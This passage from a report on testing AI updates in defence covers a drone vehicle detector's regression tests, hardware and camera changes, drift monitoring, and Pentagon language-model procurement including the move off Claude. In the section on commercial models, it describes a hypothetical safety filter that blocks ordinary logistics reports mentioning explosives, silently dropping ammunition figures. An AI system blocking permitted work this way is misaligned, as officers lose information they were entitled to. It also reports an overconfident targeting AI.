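| Difference between new and old | – | 267,000 | 642,000 |
| Difference, if at most 10% of predictions change | – | 29,000 | 67,000 |

The accuracy figures come from a standard bound,

n = (ln H − ln δ) / (2ε²)

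where ε is the permitted error, δ is the chance of exceeding it and H is the number of ways the test could mislead. If the developers learn nothing until the end, H is simply the number of models, 32. If they hear "pass" or "fail" after each test, they can adapt the next model to the answers so far. There are 2³² possible sequences of answers, and the bound has to cover them all. The formula uses the logarithm of H, so the number of cases rises by a factor of only about 2.5.

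Renggli and colleagues also found an arrangement that needs fewer test cases. If the team retires the test set as soon as a model passes, the developers will have received only "fail" results until then, so there are at most 32 situations to cover. The team then needs 63,000 cases, the same number as if it had withheld the results.

The drone project could limit developers to three submissions for each update and accept less precision. To measure accuracy within five points with 95% reliability, it would need about 600 images for one submission. For three, it would need about 820 if it retired the set after a pass, or about 1,020 if it didn't. These numbers apply only if the testers report nothing beyond pass or fail. If they also report a score for each type of vehicle, the bound no longer applies, because the developers learn more from each submission.

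The bounds are pessimistic because they hold however the developers respond, and for models of any accuracy. Far fewer examples are needed if two models are known to rarely disagree. Renggli and colleagues tried their method on eight successive entries to a competition for detecting emotion in text. Measuring the improvements to within two points would have taken 44,268 examples under the ordinary bound. No two successive entries differed on more than 10% of predictions, so the 5,509 available examples were enough.

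### When the team can't collect enough rare cases

If ambulance images come in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.2, the team needs about 5,900 of them to match 1,240 independent ones. At 20 images per flight, that means nearly 300 flights that each film an ambulance. The team could get real images fairly cheaply by borrowing ambulances and parking them in different places, but filming the same few vehicles repeatedly would soon add little new information.

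Simulation can supply as many images as the team wants, including ambulances half covered in snow, but a larger simulated test doesn't make the simulator more realistic. A run of 2,995 simulated ambulances without a failure supports a failure rate below 0.1% in the simulator, and nobody knows how much higher the rate is outside it. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), written by the Acquisition Innovation Research Center for the Pentagon's operational test office, reviewed the literature on this problem. It reports that the basic methods for checking simulations are well understood, but that uncertainty from gaps in knowledge is still hard to measure and the decision to accept a simulation for a particular use is often subjective. As with painted snow, the team can check the simulator only in conditions for which it has real images. Simulated images are more useful for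 finding failures, since the team can then try to reproduce each one with a real vehicle.

Bayesian methods let the team reuse some of the evidence from earlier tests. The team starts with a stated degree of belief, called a prior, and adjusts it as results come in. The same centre developed Bayesian methods for combining results from contractors' tests, simulations and operational trials so that evaluations take less time.

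Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, work through an example with a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. They want to show that it fails in at most one in 1,000 driving scenarios. They assume 80% confidence, before any driving, that the rate in each season is below one in 10,000. They are also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, partly because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. For possible failure rates x in winter and y in summer, the chance of seeing no failures is

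(1 − x)^a × (1 − y)^b

where a and b are the numbers of winter and summer scenarios. Many different priors fit the stated beliefs, so they use the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to 89.9%, about as much as another 120 failure-free summer scenarios would. Each further winter scenario adds less, because the stated beliefs limit how much winter driving can show about summer.

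The method's assumptions are explicit, but they fit version 1.5 badly. Only the season changes in the car example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. To use the method after retraining, the team would already have to believe that version 1.5 is no worse than version 1.4, which is what the tests are meant to find out. The car also moves from a harder season to an easier one, whereas the detector is moving onto snow. And the example assumes no failures so far, but version 1.4 got three of its 100 ambulances wrong. Carrying over evidence makes more sense when the weights are unchanged and the new conditions are plausibly easier.

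The last option is to narrow the permitted use until the evidence covers it. DoD warns that it is hard to generalise from particular tests of AI, which is a good reason to claim no more than the team tested. For example, the project could leave falling snow out of the approved conditions, because the unit can check the weather before each flight. Ambulances are harder to exclude, because no flight plan can guarantee that none will appear. The project could instead have the ground station show both lorries and ambulances as "large vehicle", so the analyst has to decide which is which.

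The objection is that a written restriction may not change what people do. A commander who needs to see a snowbound road may fly anyway, and a busy analyst may treat every "large vehicle" as a lorry. Hiding the label also hides it for the 91 ambulances in 100 that version 1.5 identifies correctly. The safety case would then depend on how well analysts recognise ambulances without the label, and the project would need a trial with enough ambulances to measure that.

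## Checking changes in hardware, sensors and operating conditions

The test results cover the detector only on the processor, with the camera and in the weather used for the test flights, however many ambulances the test team films. The drone's new onboard processor will run the same weights as the old one, but the detector may still miss an ambulance that it used to show on the analyst's screen.

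Suppose the detector gives that ambulance a score of 0.503 on the old processor and 0.497 on the new one. The second score is below the ground station's threshold of 0.5, so the analyst no longer sees the box. The detector calculates the score s from z, a sum of many weights multiplied by many inputs:

s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A score of 0.503 comes from z = 0.012 and a score of 0.497 from z = −0.012. The sum can have thousands of terms, and it has to change by only 0.024 to move the score from one value to the other.

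### Why the same weights give different scores

Developers usually train a model with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. Engineers often then convert the model to a shorter format so that it runs faster and uses less memory. A 16-bit number holds about three significant digits, and an 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the 8-bit format spreads 255 of its values evenly across that range, a weight of 0.3 becomes 38/127, or about 0.2992. Thirty errors of that size in the same direction, each multiplied by an input of 1, would change z by 0.024.

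The order in which a processor adds numbers also affects a model's results, as it does in training. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that software libraries for graphics processors choose a routine based on the processor and the size of the task, and that different routines add the numbers in different orders. One processor will typically repeat its results, but the libraries may choose different routines for two generations of processor. Results can also change with the number of images processed together, according to *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025). If the new processor will handle frames in groups of four, the team should test it with groups of four.

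A compiler translates the model into instructions for a particular processor. It may merge two steps, which removes a rounding operation, or time several routines and keep the fastest. Compiling the same weights twice can therefore produce programs with slightly different outputs. The team should test the compiled file it will deploy, record its hash in the manifest and copy that file to every drone.

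### How large the effects are

Rounding differences alone seem to change very few decisions. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small 32-bit image classifier on four Raspberry Pi single-board computers. With the same kind of arithmetic routines, all 1,000 outputs were identical on every board, across three processor designs. When they changed only the arithmetic library on the same board, every output changed but the labels stayed the same. They tested only one small network this way and didn't compare larger 32-bit models across boards. They also cite Schlögl and colleagues, who designed images close to a decision boundary so that the label changed from one processor to another.

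Compression to 8 bits has a much larger effect. The 8-bit version of the small classifier gave a different label from the 32-bit version on 2.7% of images, and for two larger classifiers, the labels differed on 8.0% and 6.8%. The 8-bit outputs were identical on all the boards that Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra tried, because adding whole numbers involves no rounding. An 8-bit model can therefore behave the same on every drone and still differ from the model that the team tested.

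*Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (2026) compares 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a bird classifier on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a board built for running models on edge devices. The 16-bit version agreed with the 32-bit version on 1,881 of 1,882 images. Converting to 8 bits cut accuracy from 92.7% to 84.8%. Retraining the model with the 8-bit rounding built in brought accuracy back to about 89%, but that version was still less accurate than the 16-bit one and ran more slowly.

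Object detectors follow a similar pattern. Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, converted five sizes of a widely used detector to lower numerical precision. The 16-bit versions lost almost no accuracy. The 8-bit versions lost between 0.03 and 0.07 in mean average precision. The smallest model, which is the most likely to fit on a drone, lost the most, falling from 0.405 to 0.333. Image noise sometimes increased the loss. For the medium-sized detector, their figures imply that mild noise raised it from 0.037 to about 0.051. Cameras produce more noise at dusk, so a test on clean midday images could understate how much accuracy an 8-bit detector loses in use.

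Converting a detector to 8 bits usually requires sample images, which the software uses to choose the range of values for each layer. If the drone's developers supplied only summer images, values from bright snow could fall outside the range and be cut off. The sample images affect the finished model, so they belong in the baseline, and they shouldn't come from the independent test set. Karimov and colleagues found no consistent improvement from adding noisy and blurred images to the sample.

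The US Department of Defense requires evaluators to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for another platform. Conversion can make a model fail completely. An 8-bit waste detector in *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) found nothing because every class score was zero, and it was slower than the original despite being about a quarter of the size. A smaller loss of accuracy would be easier to overlook. In *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), conversion raised the average error in measuring a cucumber from 0.82 to 1.12 cm. Given these results, a project should treat an 8-bit version as a new model and repeat all the regression tests.

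### Replaying the same images on both processors

To check the drone's new processor, the team replays recorded inputs on the old and new processors and compares the results. It should first replay the inputs twice on the old processor, because any difference between those two runs cannot come from the new hardware.

1. Save the camera frames and also the resized images that the detector receives. Replaying the resized images tests the model alone. Replaying the original frames also tests the resizing and colour correction, which may behave differently on the new processor.
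2. Check which software actually ran. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra asked for one arithmetic library, and the program accepted the request without an error and used another. They had to exclude those runs from their evidence.
3. Compare every raw score and box position before applying the threshold. This can reveal a fault that hasn't yet changed a label.
4. Compare the decisions, meaning the boxes and labels that the analyst would see, with each other and with the correct answers.
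5. Have a person examine the cases near the threshold, and those where two labels have almost the same score.
6. Measure delay and memory use in the heat and under a full workload.
7. Repeat the tests of the whole system, from the camera to the analyst's screen, including a rehearsed rollback on the new processor.

Suppose the developers prepare 16-bit and 8-bit builds of version 1.5 for the new processor, and the team replays 2,000 test images that each show one vehicle. Of these vehicles, 100 are ambulances.

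| Compared with the old processor | 16-bit build | 8-bit build |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any score | 0.004 | 0.21 |
| Displayed boxes that disappeared | 2 | 41 |
| Boxes that newly appeared | 1 | 23 |
| Displayed labels that changed | 0 | 37 |
| Ambulances no longer labelled correctly | 0 | 5 |
| Average time per image | 24 ms | 13 ms |

The 8-bit build is nearly twice as fast, but it misses five ambulances that the old processor detected. Both builds need a new model number, but only the 16-bit build is close enough to version 1.5 for that version's accuracy results to still apply.

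### Setting the tolerances

Requiring identical scores on a different processor would be unreasonable, so before the replay the team should set one limit on how much scores may differ and another on how much decisions may differ.

The limit on scores can come from the ambulances already in the test set. Suppose no score changes by more than t. An ambulance with score a, whose nearest rival label scores r, is certain to keep its box and its label if

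a − t ≥ 0.5 and a − r > 2t

The second condition uses 2t because, in the worst case, the right label's score falls by t while the rival's rises by t. If the lowest-scoring ambulance in the set scores 0.512 and the narrowest gap between labels is 0.016, any t below 0.008 keeps every ambulance in the set correctly labelled. The 16-bit build's largest change is 0.004, half that limit.

This guarantee doesn't cover ambulances the drone has not yet encountered. The team can roughly estimate the effect on those by counting how many scores lie close to the threshold. If 30 of the 2,000 vehicles score between 0.49 and 0.51, about 12 lie within 0.004 of the 0.5 threshold. Detections could then appear or disappear for at most about 0.6% of vehicles, and only if all 12 scores crossed the threshold.

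A sensible limit on changed decisions might be no lost ambulance detections and at most one changed box in every 500 for other vehicles, with a person looking at each change. Even if no decisions change in a replay of 2,000 independent images, the zero-failure rule supports only the claim that the rate of changed decisions is below about 0.15%.

The pattern of the differences matters as well as their size. Rounding usually produces small differences in both directions. If most scores fall slightly, or only the scores of red vehicles do, a mistake such as swapped colour channels is a more likely cause. The team should find the cause even when the results are within the limits, because such a mistake could produce larger errors in different lighting.

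### Delay, memory and heat

The camera takes 25 images a second, so the detector has 40 milliseconds to process each one. Even if it averages 24 ms, the slowest 1% of images might take 70 ms. When the detector falls behind, the drone either skips images or shows old boxes on new images. A vehicle travelling at 15 metres a second moves three metres in 0.2 seconds, which in a slow queue could be enough to put an "ambulance" label on the lorry behind.

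Published speeds often leave out part of the processing time. The bird classifier's figure of about 3 ms per image excludes decoding and resizing, and was measured with nothing else running. The drone team should measure the time from when the camera takes an image to when the box appears on the analyst's screen, with the video encoder and radio running. It should also record peak memory over a full mission and in scenes crowded with vehicles, because a program that slowly uses up its memory can pass a short test but crash in the third hour.

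Heat can slow a processor that passed every test in a laboratory. When a chip reaches its temperature limit, it lowers its own speed to cool down, which engineers call throttling. Roy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat*, simulated a robot whose chip has a limit of 90 °C. Its temperature settles at

air temperature + R × P

where P is the power in watts and R is the rise in temperature for each watt. With R = 2 and P = 25, the rise is 50 °C. At an air temperature of 35 °C the chip settles at 85 °C and never throttles. At 45 °C it would reach 95 °C, so it hits the limit after about a minute. Running the largest detector nonstop at 45 °C left the simulated robot without an on-time result for 12.5 seconds at one point, and at 55 °C for 91 seconds. Roy and colleagues chose harsh values for a sealed, sunlit box, so these figures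 are a warning about indoor tests rather than a forecast for the drone.

Measurements on real boards vary widely. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a Raspberry Pi running a model that handles images and text began to throttle after 14 to 17 minutes and ended about 24% slower, so a ten-minute test would have missed the slowdown. An older Pi ran the compressed cucumber detector for 30 minutes at 21 °C and stayed far below its temperature limit. *ThermE* (2026), which covers a language model on a larger Jetson board, found that the built-in protection acts only once the chip has used up most of its thermal margin. The drone should therefore log the chip's temperature as well as the detector's speed, because temperature gives earlier warning.

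The team should run its heat test on both builds of the detector for as long as the longest mission, in the drone's closed housing, at the highest air temperature the project permits. The test should include time on the ground in the sun before take-off, when no air is flowing past the drone. In *Decoder-Free Distillation for Quantized Image Restoration* (2026), 16-bit and 32-bit image models caused a Jetson board to throttle, while a compressed one ran cooler and kept its speed. A slightly less accurate detector that maintains its speed might serve a unit in a hot desert better, but the compressed version would first have to pass the accuracy tests.

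### A new camera or lens

Replaying old images can't show whether the detector works with a new camera, because those images still have the old camera's sharpness, colour, noise and distortion. A perfect match in the replay would show only that the processor and software behave as before. The team has to treat a new camera as a change in the input data.

A lens can change the size of every vehicle in the image. When the camera points straight down, the width of ground covered by one pixel is

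height × pixel spacing / focal length

From 1,000 metres, with pixels 4 micrometres apart and a 50 mm lens, each pixel covers 0.08 metres, so an ambulance 6.4 metres long covers 80 pixels. A 25 mm lens shows a wider area, but the ambulance shrinks to 40 pixels. The bird study gives an idea of how much this might reduce accuracy. When the developers reduced the images to 128 pixels across and enlarged them again, their classifier got 90% right. It got 81% right at 64 pixels and 64% at 32 pixels. They warn that results on real distant images would probably be worse, because shrinking a good image doesn't reproduce haze, motion blur or video compression. For the same reason, the drone team can use altered old images to look for problems with a new lens but not to approve it.

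A better test is to fly both cameras side by side over the same vehicles. Both then record the same light, ground and traffic, people need to label each vehicle only once, and the team can compare the results in pairs, as it did for the two versions of the detector. The flights have to include enough ambulances and cover the approved range of light and snow. The team also needs to run a short version of this test for some smaller changes, such as new camera software that alters the exposure or a replacement lens from another maker.

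The training data may also not suit the new camera. The Ministry of Defence's examples of accurate data include training data from sensors with the same characteristics as those on the target system. If version 1.5 performs poorly with the new camera, the developers may have to retrain it on images from that camera, and the rest of the evidence would then need to be re-examined.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a report by Defense One, describes an experimental US Air Force program that learned to find a single missile from a slanting angle. Officers then gave it data from a different sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right about 25% of the time but was 90% confident in its answers. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the report does not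 show how much each change contributed to the errors.

The false confidence matters for monitoring because low confidence scores may not reveal when a detector is performing poorly. The bird classifier's developers tested it on species it had never learned, and a confidence threshold that kept 95% of the familiar birds rejected only 22% of the unfamiliar ones.

### When the surroundings change

The detector can also lose accuracy when nobody has touched the drone. Statisticians write the chance of meeting image x with correct answer y as

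P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

The first part, P(x), is how often each kind of image occurs. It changes when snow falls or the unit moves to a city. The second part, P(y | x), is how likely each answer is to be correct for a given image, and it can change while the images look the same. Suppose the local health service buys a hundred white vans and uses them as unmarked ambulances. An image of a white van looks the same as it did last month, but the answer "lorry" is now wrong more often.

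The remedy depends on what has changed. If only the images have changed, the old labels are still right, and the developers can add images of the new conditions to the training data. If the right answers have changed, they also need to correct the old labels, or the retrained model will learn outdated answers. If an image no longer contains enough information to determine the answer, retraining will not help, and analysts need another source.

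When ambulances become rarer, the mix of images a detector sees and the chance that a given image shows an ambulance can both change. Suppose the detector recognises 91% of ambulances and wrongly labels 1% of other vehicles as ambulances. If ambulances are 2% of traffic, about 65% of its "ambulance" labels are correct. If they fall to 0.5%, only about 31% are correct, even though the detector recognises both kinds of vehicle as well as before. Analysts might then start to ignore the label.

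### What is public about defence systems in new conditions

The best-known figures are for Maven, a Pentagon system that uses AI to pick out possible targets. Air Force Times reported in 2026 that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The Kyiv Independent gives similar figures for tanks and attributes the drop to snow. Both credit Bloomberg, so they count as one piece of evidence. Air Force Times doesn't give the number of images, the software version or the rules for counting an answer as correct.

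*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book on Maven, describes models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The account is second-hand, but it is consistent with models having learned the background along with the object.

An enemy can deliberately change the images a model receives. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* describes vivid stripes on Russian military vehicles in Ukraine, apparently painted to confuse the AI on Ukrainian drones. Two specialists expected the paint to have some effect, but the report doesn't measure it. One of them, Todd Humphreys, pointed out that developers would need thousands of images of striped vehicles to retrain a model, and that the Russians could then change the pattern.

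Reference data can also go out of date. In February 2026 a missile killed at least 168 people at a school in Minab, Iran. According to Air Force Times, people briefed on early findings told CNN that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence that didn't show the school. Former officials blamed people for not updating the data, rather than AI, and the Pentagon had given no official explanation when the article appeared. The case suggests that a monitoring team should check the date of any map or database it uses to decide whether the detector was right, though it isn't evidence that a model failed.

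These accounts make it plausible that new conditions can cause very large losses in accuracy. They don't include a controlled test of one frozen model before and after a single change, so the drone team can't use them to estimate how much accuracy to expect in a new place.

### Measuring drift

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in how they relate to the correct answers, that can degrade an unchanged model. Software can measure drift in the inputs without any correct answers. One common measure, the population stability index, compares the share of images in each of several groups:

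index = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of group i in the test images and qᵢ is its share in recent flights. The team might group images by brightness, as in this example with invented figures.

| Brightness | Test images | Recent images | Contribution to the index | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 20% | 10% | −0.10 × ln(0.5) = 0.069 | 84% |
| Medium | 60% | 50% | −0.10 × ln(0.833) = 0.018 | 94% |
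| Bright | 20% | 40% | 0.20 × ln(2) = 0.139 | 96% |

The index is about 0.23, which counts as moderate drift under a rule of thumb from banking that treats values below 0.1 as minor and above 0.25 as serious. But the detector does better in bright images, so if its accuracy in each group stays the same, its overall accuracy rises from 92.4% to 93.8%. An alarm would have correctly flagged the change in the images, but it would have been a mistake to read it as a sign of lost performance.

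The index can also stay at zero when the detector is failing. If the hundred unmarked ambulances arrived, for example, the detector would mislabel them but brightness wouldn't change. The index can rise by chance, too. With three groups, a random sample of 20 recent images would give an index of about 0.1 on average even if nothing had changed, so the team should calculate the index over many flights.

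A drift alarm is still a useful reason to investigate, and it can come weeks before anyone knows the correct answers. The team should monitor features that plausibly affect the detector, such as brightness, snow cover, vehicle size in pixels and the share of each label. When an alarm goes off, the team should check recent images before deciding whether to retrain.

### Checking performance when answers arrive late or never

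The drone's images come without verified labels, so the team has to check what was really in a sample of them. A purely random sample would waste most of that effort, because only about one vehicle in fifty is an ambulance. It is better to check some groups more heavily and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards.

Suppose that in one month the detector labels 200 vehicles as ambulances and 4,000 as lorries. Analysts check all 200 and find that 170 really are ambulances. They also check 400 lorries chosen at random and find three ambulances among them, which suggests about 30 among all 4,000. The detector therefore recognised an estimated

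170 / (170 + 30) = 85%

of these ambulances. This estimate is weak because it depends on three mistakes. Taking chance into account, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 96%. It also leaves out ambulances that the detector labelled as something else or didn't find at all, so the team needs to search some video without boxes. The people who check should label each vehicle before they see the detector's answer. The Ministry of Defence already recommends extra checks by a subject matter expert where AI supports important or risky decisions, and the project could record those checks as part of the sample.

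Other sensors can help check some of the detector's labels. If friendly ambulances carry position trackers, software can compare each known position with the detector's label. A photograph taken from the ground or by a second drone can settle a doubtful case days later. These comparisons are less useful when both sources fail together. For example, two cameras in the same fog may both show an empty road because the fog hides the vehicles on it. Tracked ambulances may also be cleaner or better marked than others, which would make the detector appear more accurate than it is.

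Analysts' reports are quick and easy to collect, and may describe kinds of mistake that no test included. A button on the screen that saves the image and the full version number would make reporting easier. But analysts can't report an ambulance that they and the detector both missed. The number of reports also depends on how busy or tired analysts are, so a month with few reports may not mean that the detector improved. The team should use reports to find problems and the labelled sample to estimate how common they are.

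### Running a new version silently

Before version 1.5 replaces version 1.4, the drone can run both on the same live video and show analysts only the results from version 1.4. This lets the team see how version 1.5 handles real weather, vibration and traffic without its errors misleading analysts. People then label the images on which the versions disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree, since both versions may be wrong there.

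Two models need more computing power than one, so silent running could slow down the version analysts rely on. If the new processor can't run both within 40 ms, the team can run version 1.5 later on recorded video. The team should use recordings made on the drone, because video sent over the radio link usually loses some detail.

Silent running doesn't show how analysts would react to the new version. It is also biased, because analysts steer the camera towards whatever version 1.4 has marked, so version 1.5 mostly gets footage of places where the old version detected something. If version 1.4 misses an ambulance at the edge of a wood and the analyst therefore turns the camera away, there is no footage to show whether version 1.5 would have detected it. Some flights along fixed routes would reduce this bias.

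The trial should end after an agreed number of ambulances and conditions rather than an agreed number of weeks, because a month of video from flights over an empty valley would provide almost no evidence.

### Triggers for retesting, restriction and withdrawal

Like the pass criteria, the triggers for action in service should be fixed before release. The limits below are invented.

| What happens | Response |
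|---|---|
| Drift index above 0.25 for two weeks | Label a fresh sample within seven days |
| Four or more mistakes in a month's 30 sightings of tracked ambulances | Retest on recent images; a second analyst checks all lorries and ambulances meanwhile |
| Same result two months running | Stop using the detector in the affected conditions |
| One confirmed ambulance labelled as a military vehicle | Suspend the detector in similar conditions until the risk owner has reviewed the case |
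| More than 1% of images take over 40 ms | Limit flight time or air temperature until the cause is known |
| New processor, library or compiled file | Replay comparison before use |
| New camera, lens or camera software | Side-by-side flight before use |
| Snow falling, or any other condition outside the approved use | Switch the detector off for that flight |
| Too few images checked in a month | Restrict use until the checks resume |

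The limit of four mistakes is a compromise between catching a fall in accuracy quickly and avoiding false alarms. If the detector's true accuracy on these ambulances is 94% and each sighting is independent, it will make at least four mistakes in 30 about 10% of the time, so the unit should expect roughly one false alarm a year. If accuracy has fallen to 85%, the alarm has about a 68% chance of going off in the first month and a 90% chance of going off within two months. A limit of three would catch the fall sooner but would raise a false alarm about every four months, and people soon learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong.

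The row about missing checks may be the hardest to enforce. A unit is likely to stop labelling images when it is busiest, and that is also when it may be flying in new places and relying most on the detector. If the checks stop while the detector stays in use, the safety case no longer has evidence that the detector still works, even though no figure has got worse. The risk owner should know within days, and decide whether to find someone to do the checks or accept flying without them for a fixed period.

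## Updating models bought from commercial suppliers

The drone project decides when its detector changes, and it holds the weights, the training images and a record of both. An organisation that buys a general language model usually does not have the weights, the training data or a record of either, and the supplier chooses when to release a new version and withdraw the old one.

Suppose the headquarters of the unit that flies the drone uses a commercial language model to summarise logistics reports. Every evening 40 sub-units report their fuel, ammunition, medical supplies and working vehicles, and the model condenses these reports into one page for the logistics officer. The most serious error is to leave out or understate a critical shortage, such as a company with no working ambulance.

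A new model can change the summary, but so can smaller changes. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the model receives before each request. If someone adds "be brief" to it, the model may drop a shortage from the end of the page. A safety filter is a separate program that blocks requests or answers it classes as harmful. After an update, it might reject reports that mention explosives, and the ammunition figures would disappear from the summary. If the tool looks up stock levels in a database, a renamed column could leave the model working from last week's numbers. None of these changes alters the weights or the model's name, so the baseline manifest needs a separate entry for each part.

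A headquarters that runs the model on its own servers can check the hash of the weights. If the supplier runs the model, the headquarters sends text over a network and must rely on the supplier to say what produced the reply. British policy makes no exception for models run by suppliers. JSP 936 requires the risk owner to have enough information to understand the risk, and the ministry's configuration rules cover off-the-shelf products.

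### The 30-day criterion

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy memo on 9 January 2026. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth writes that the department can't work with models that are months or years old. He directs the Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a schedule with suppliers that lets the department deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases.

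The criterion concerns what suppliers and the department must be able to do. It leaves up to a month for testing and doesn't order every unit to switch by day 30. But under the memo, being able to deliver quickly helps a supplier win the contract, while keeping an old version running as the buyer tests the new one does not.

Hegseth also wants to eliminate "blockers". His list includes test and evaluation, contracting, hiring and authorisations to operate (the security approvals a system needs before it can run on a military network). He probably counts test policy itself as an obstacle, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", although he could mean removing whatever gets in the way of testing. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that doesn't come from statute. DoD Manual 5000.101 would be an obvious candidate for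 a waiver, but it already excludes generative AI.

Under the memo, decisions about future funding will depend mainly on how much people use an AI system and on its "mission impact". A summary tool that hundreds of officers like could score well on usage even if it left one shortage a week out of its summaries. Its mission impact score would reflect those omissions only if somebody defines mission impact to include mistakes.

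### The argument over speed and testing

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of a model that doesn't behave quite as people intend. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, adds that relying on a single model was a mistake, because the leading supplier can change every month and troops could be left with an inferior model (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

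*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), independently supports the complaint about delay. It puts the average time for 79 major weapon programmes to deliver their first capability at about 12 years, up from 10 years in a similar count in 2019.

GAO describes testing as a "canary in the coal mine" that reveals plans that were unrealistic from the start, though programmes often blame delays on the problems testing finds. It recommends involving testers early, testing in short cycles, giving testers access to digital models of the system, and collecting users' views throughout. It doesn't conclude that the department should test less. The department's test policies only partly reflected these practices, and the gaps were largest in the two purchasing routes that account for most spending on weapons. The department agreed with seven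 of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The audit covered weapon systems, so it provides little direct evidence about chatbots, but short test cycles would suit a product that changes every few months.

The department has meanwhile reduced its capacity to test. According to GAO, in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to cut civilian staff and drop any function that was redundant or not required by statute. A second memo in November 2025 called for less test oversight, simpler requirements and better test infrastructure. GAO didn't assess that memo's effects because it had already sent the department its draft report. The cuts make it harder to see who would do the extra work if new models arrive every month, especially as the test organisations already struggle to match private-sector pay. The cuts don't prove, however, that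 anyone tested a language model badly.

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, expects a slightly higher risk of automation bias in the first weeks after a switch to a new model. Automation bias is the tendency to leave too much to a machine. Users will have learned to check for the old model's mistakes, but the new one will make different ones. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues supports her view, since people did worse after an update that changed where an AI failed.

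Whether a 30-day target is reasonable depends largely on the task. A team can compare two models on stored logistics reports within days, so the target seems reasonable for a summary tool. A model that helps commanders choose targets needs realistic trials with its users, which may take months.

### ChatGPT joins GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the department's portal for commercial language models. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for a workforce of more than three million, and had almost 1.7 million users by July. The models on it also change. In April the department added two newer versions of Gemini, according to *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026).

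OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined the portal on 31 August. When the portal opened in December, officials said ChatGPT would soon follow, but adding it took more than eight months. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the launch followed months of security testing. This delay is a poor measure of how long an ordinary update would take, because a new supplier also has to agree a contract and get its hosting approved.

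*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both products cleared Impact Level 5, the highest authorisation for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. That approval concerns where the data goes and who can access it, so a model could meet every security requirement and still leave an ambulance shortage out of a summary. The department lists logistics among the intended uses, so a unit that wants to use ChatGPT for logistics needs its own evidence of accuracy. It will also need to renew that evidence, because the department plans to add features and users can build custom versions on top of the model.

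### Moving classified work off Claude

Anthropic's Claude was the first language model approved for classified American military networks. The Defense Department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. By early March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its products phased out within six months.

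Swapping a model is easier than moving the work built around it. A source close to Palantir, which runs the Maven system, told Scientific American that the swap itself is simple. But Maven used many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's coding tool, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). One contractor expected recertification to take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, estimated 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in programs such as Excel.

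Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that the department signed agreements with seven other companies on 1 May for its classified networks. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved, and that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago". By early October a spokesperson had said that the department no longer used Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

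A BBC report, published in Spanish by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, gives a different account of Maven. It describes Claude as built into Maven and cites several people who said Claude was still in use until the week before the announcement. Michael may have meant only the main workloads, or one of the accounts may be wrong. If a user had reported a bad summary from Maven in August, investigators would have needed a log that named the model behind it, because even well-placed people disagreed about which one was running.

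The whole move took about seven months, well under Saunders's estimate, perhaps because changing a model inside an approved system takes less work than approving a new one. Officials may also have shortened some of the checks.

The most detailed public account of comparative testing is The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on comments from an unnamed senior official. Tests began in early March with 25 "power users" in five regional commands, on a platform separate from Maven. The models gave different answers to the same prompts, and each did better with prompts adapted to it. The official gave no measurements or rankings but said the department might publish the final evaluation.

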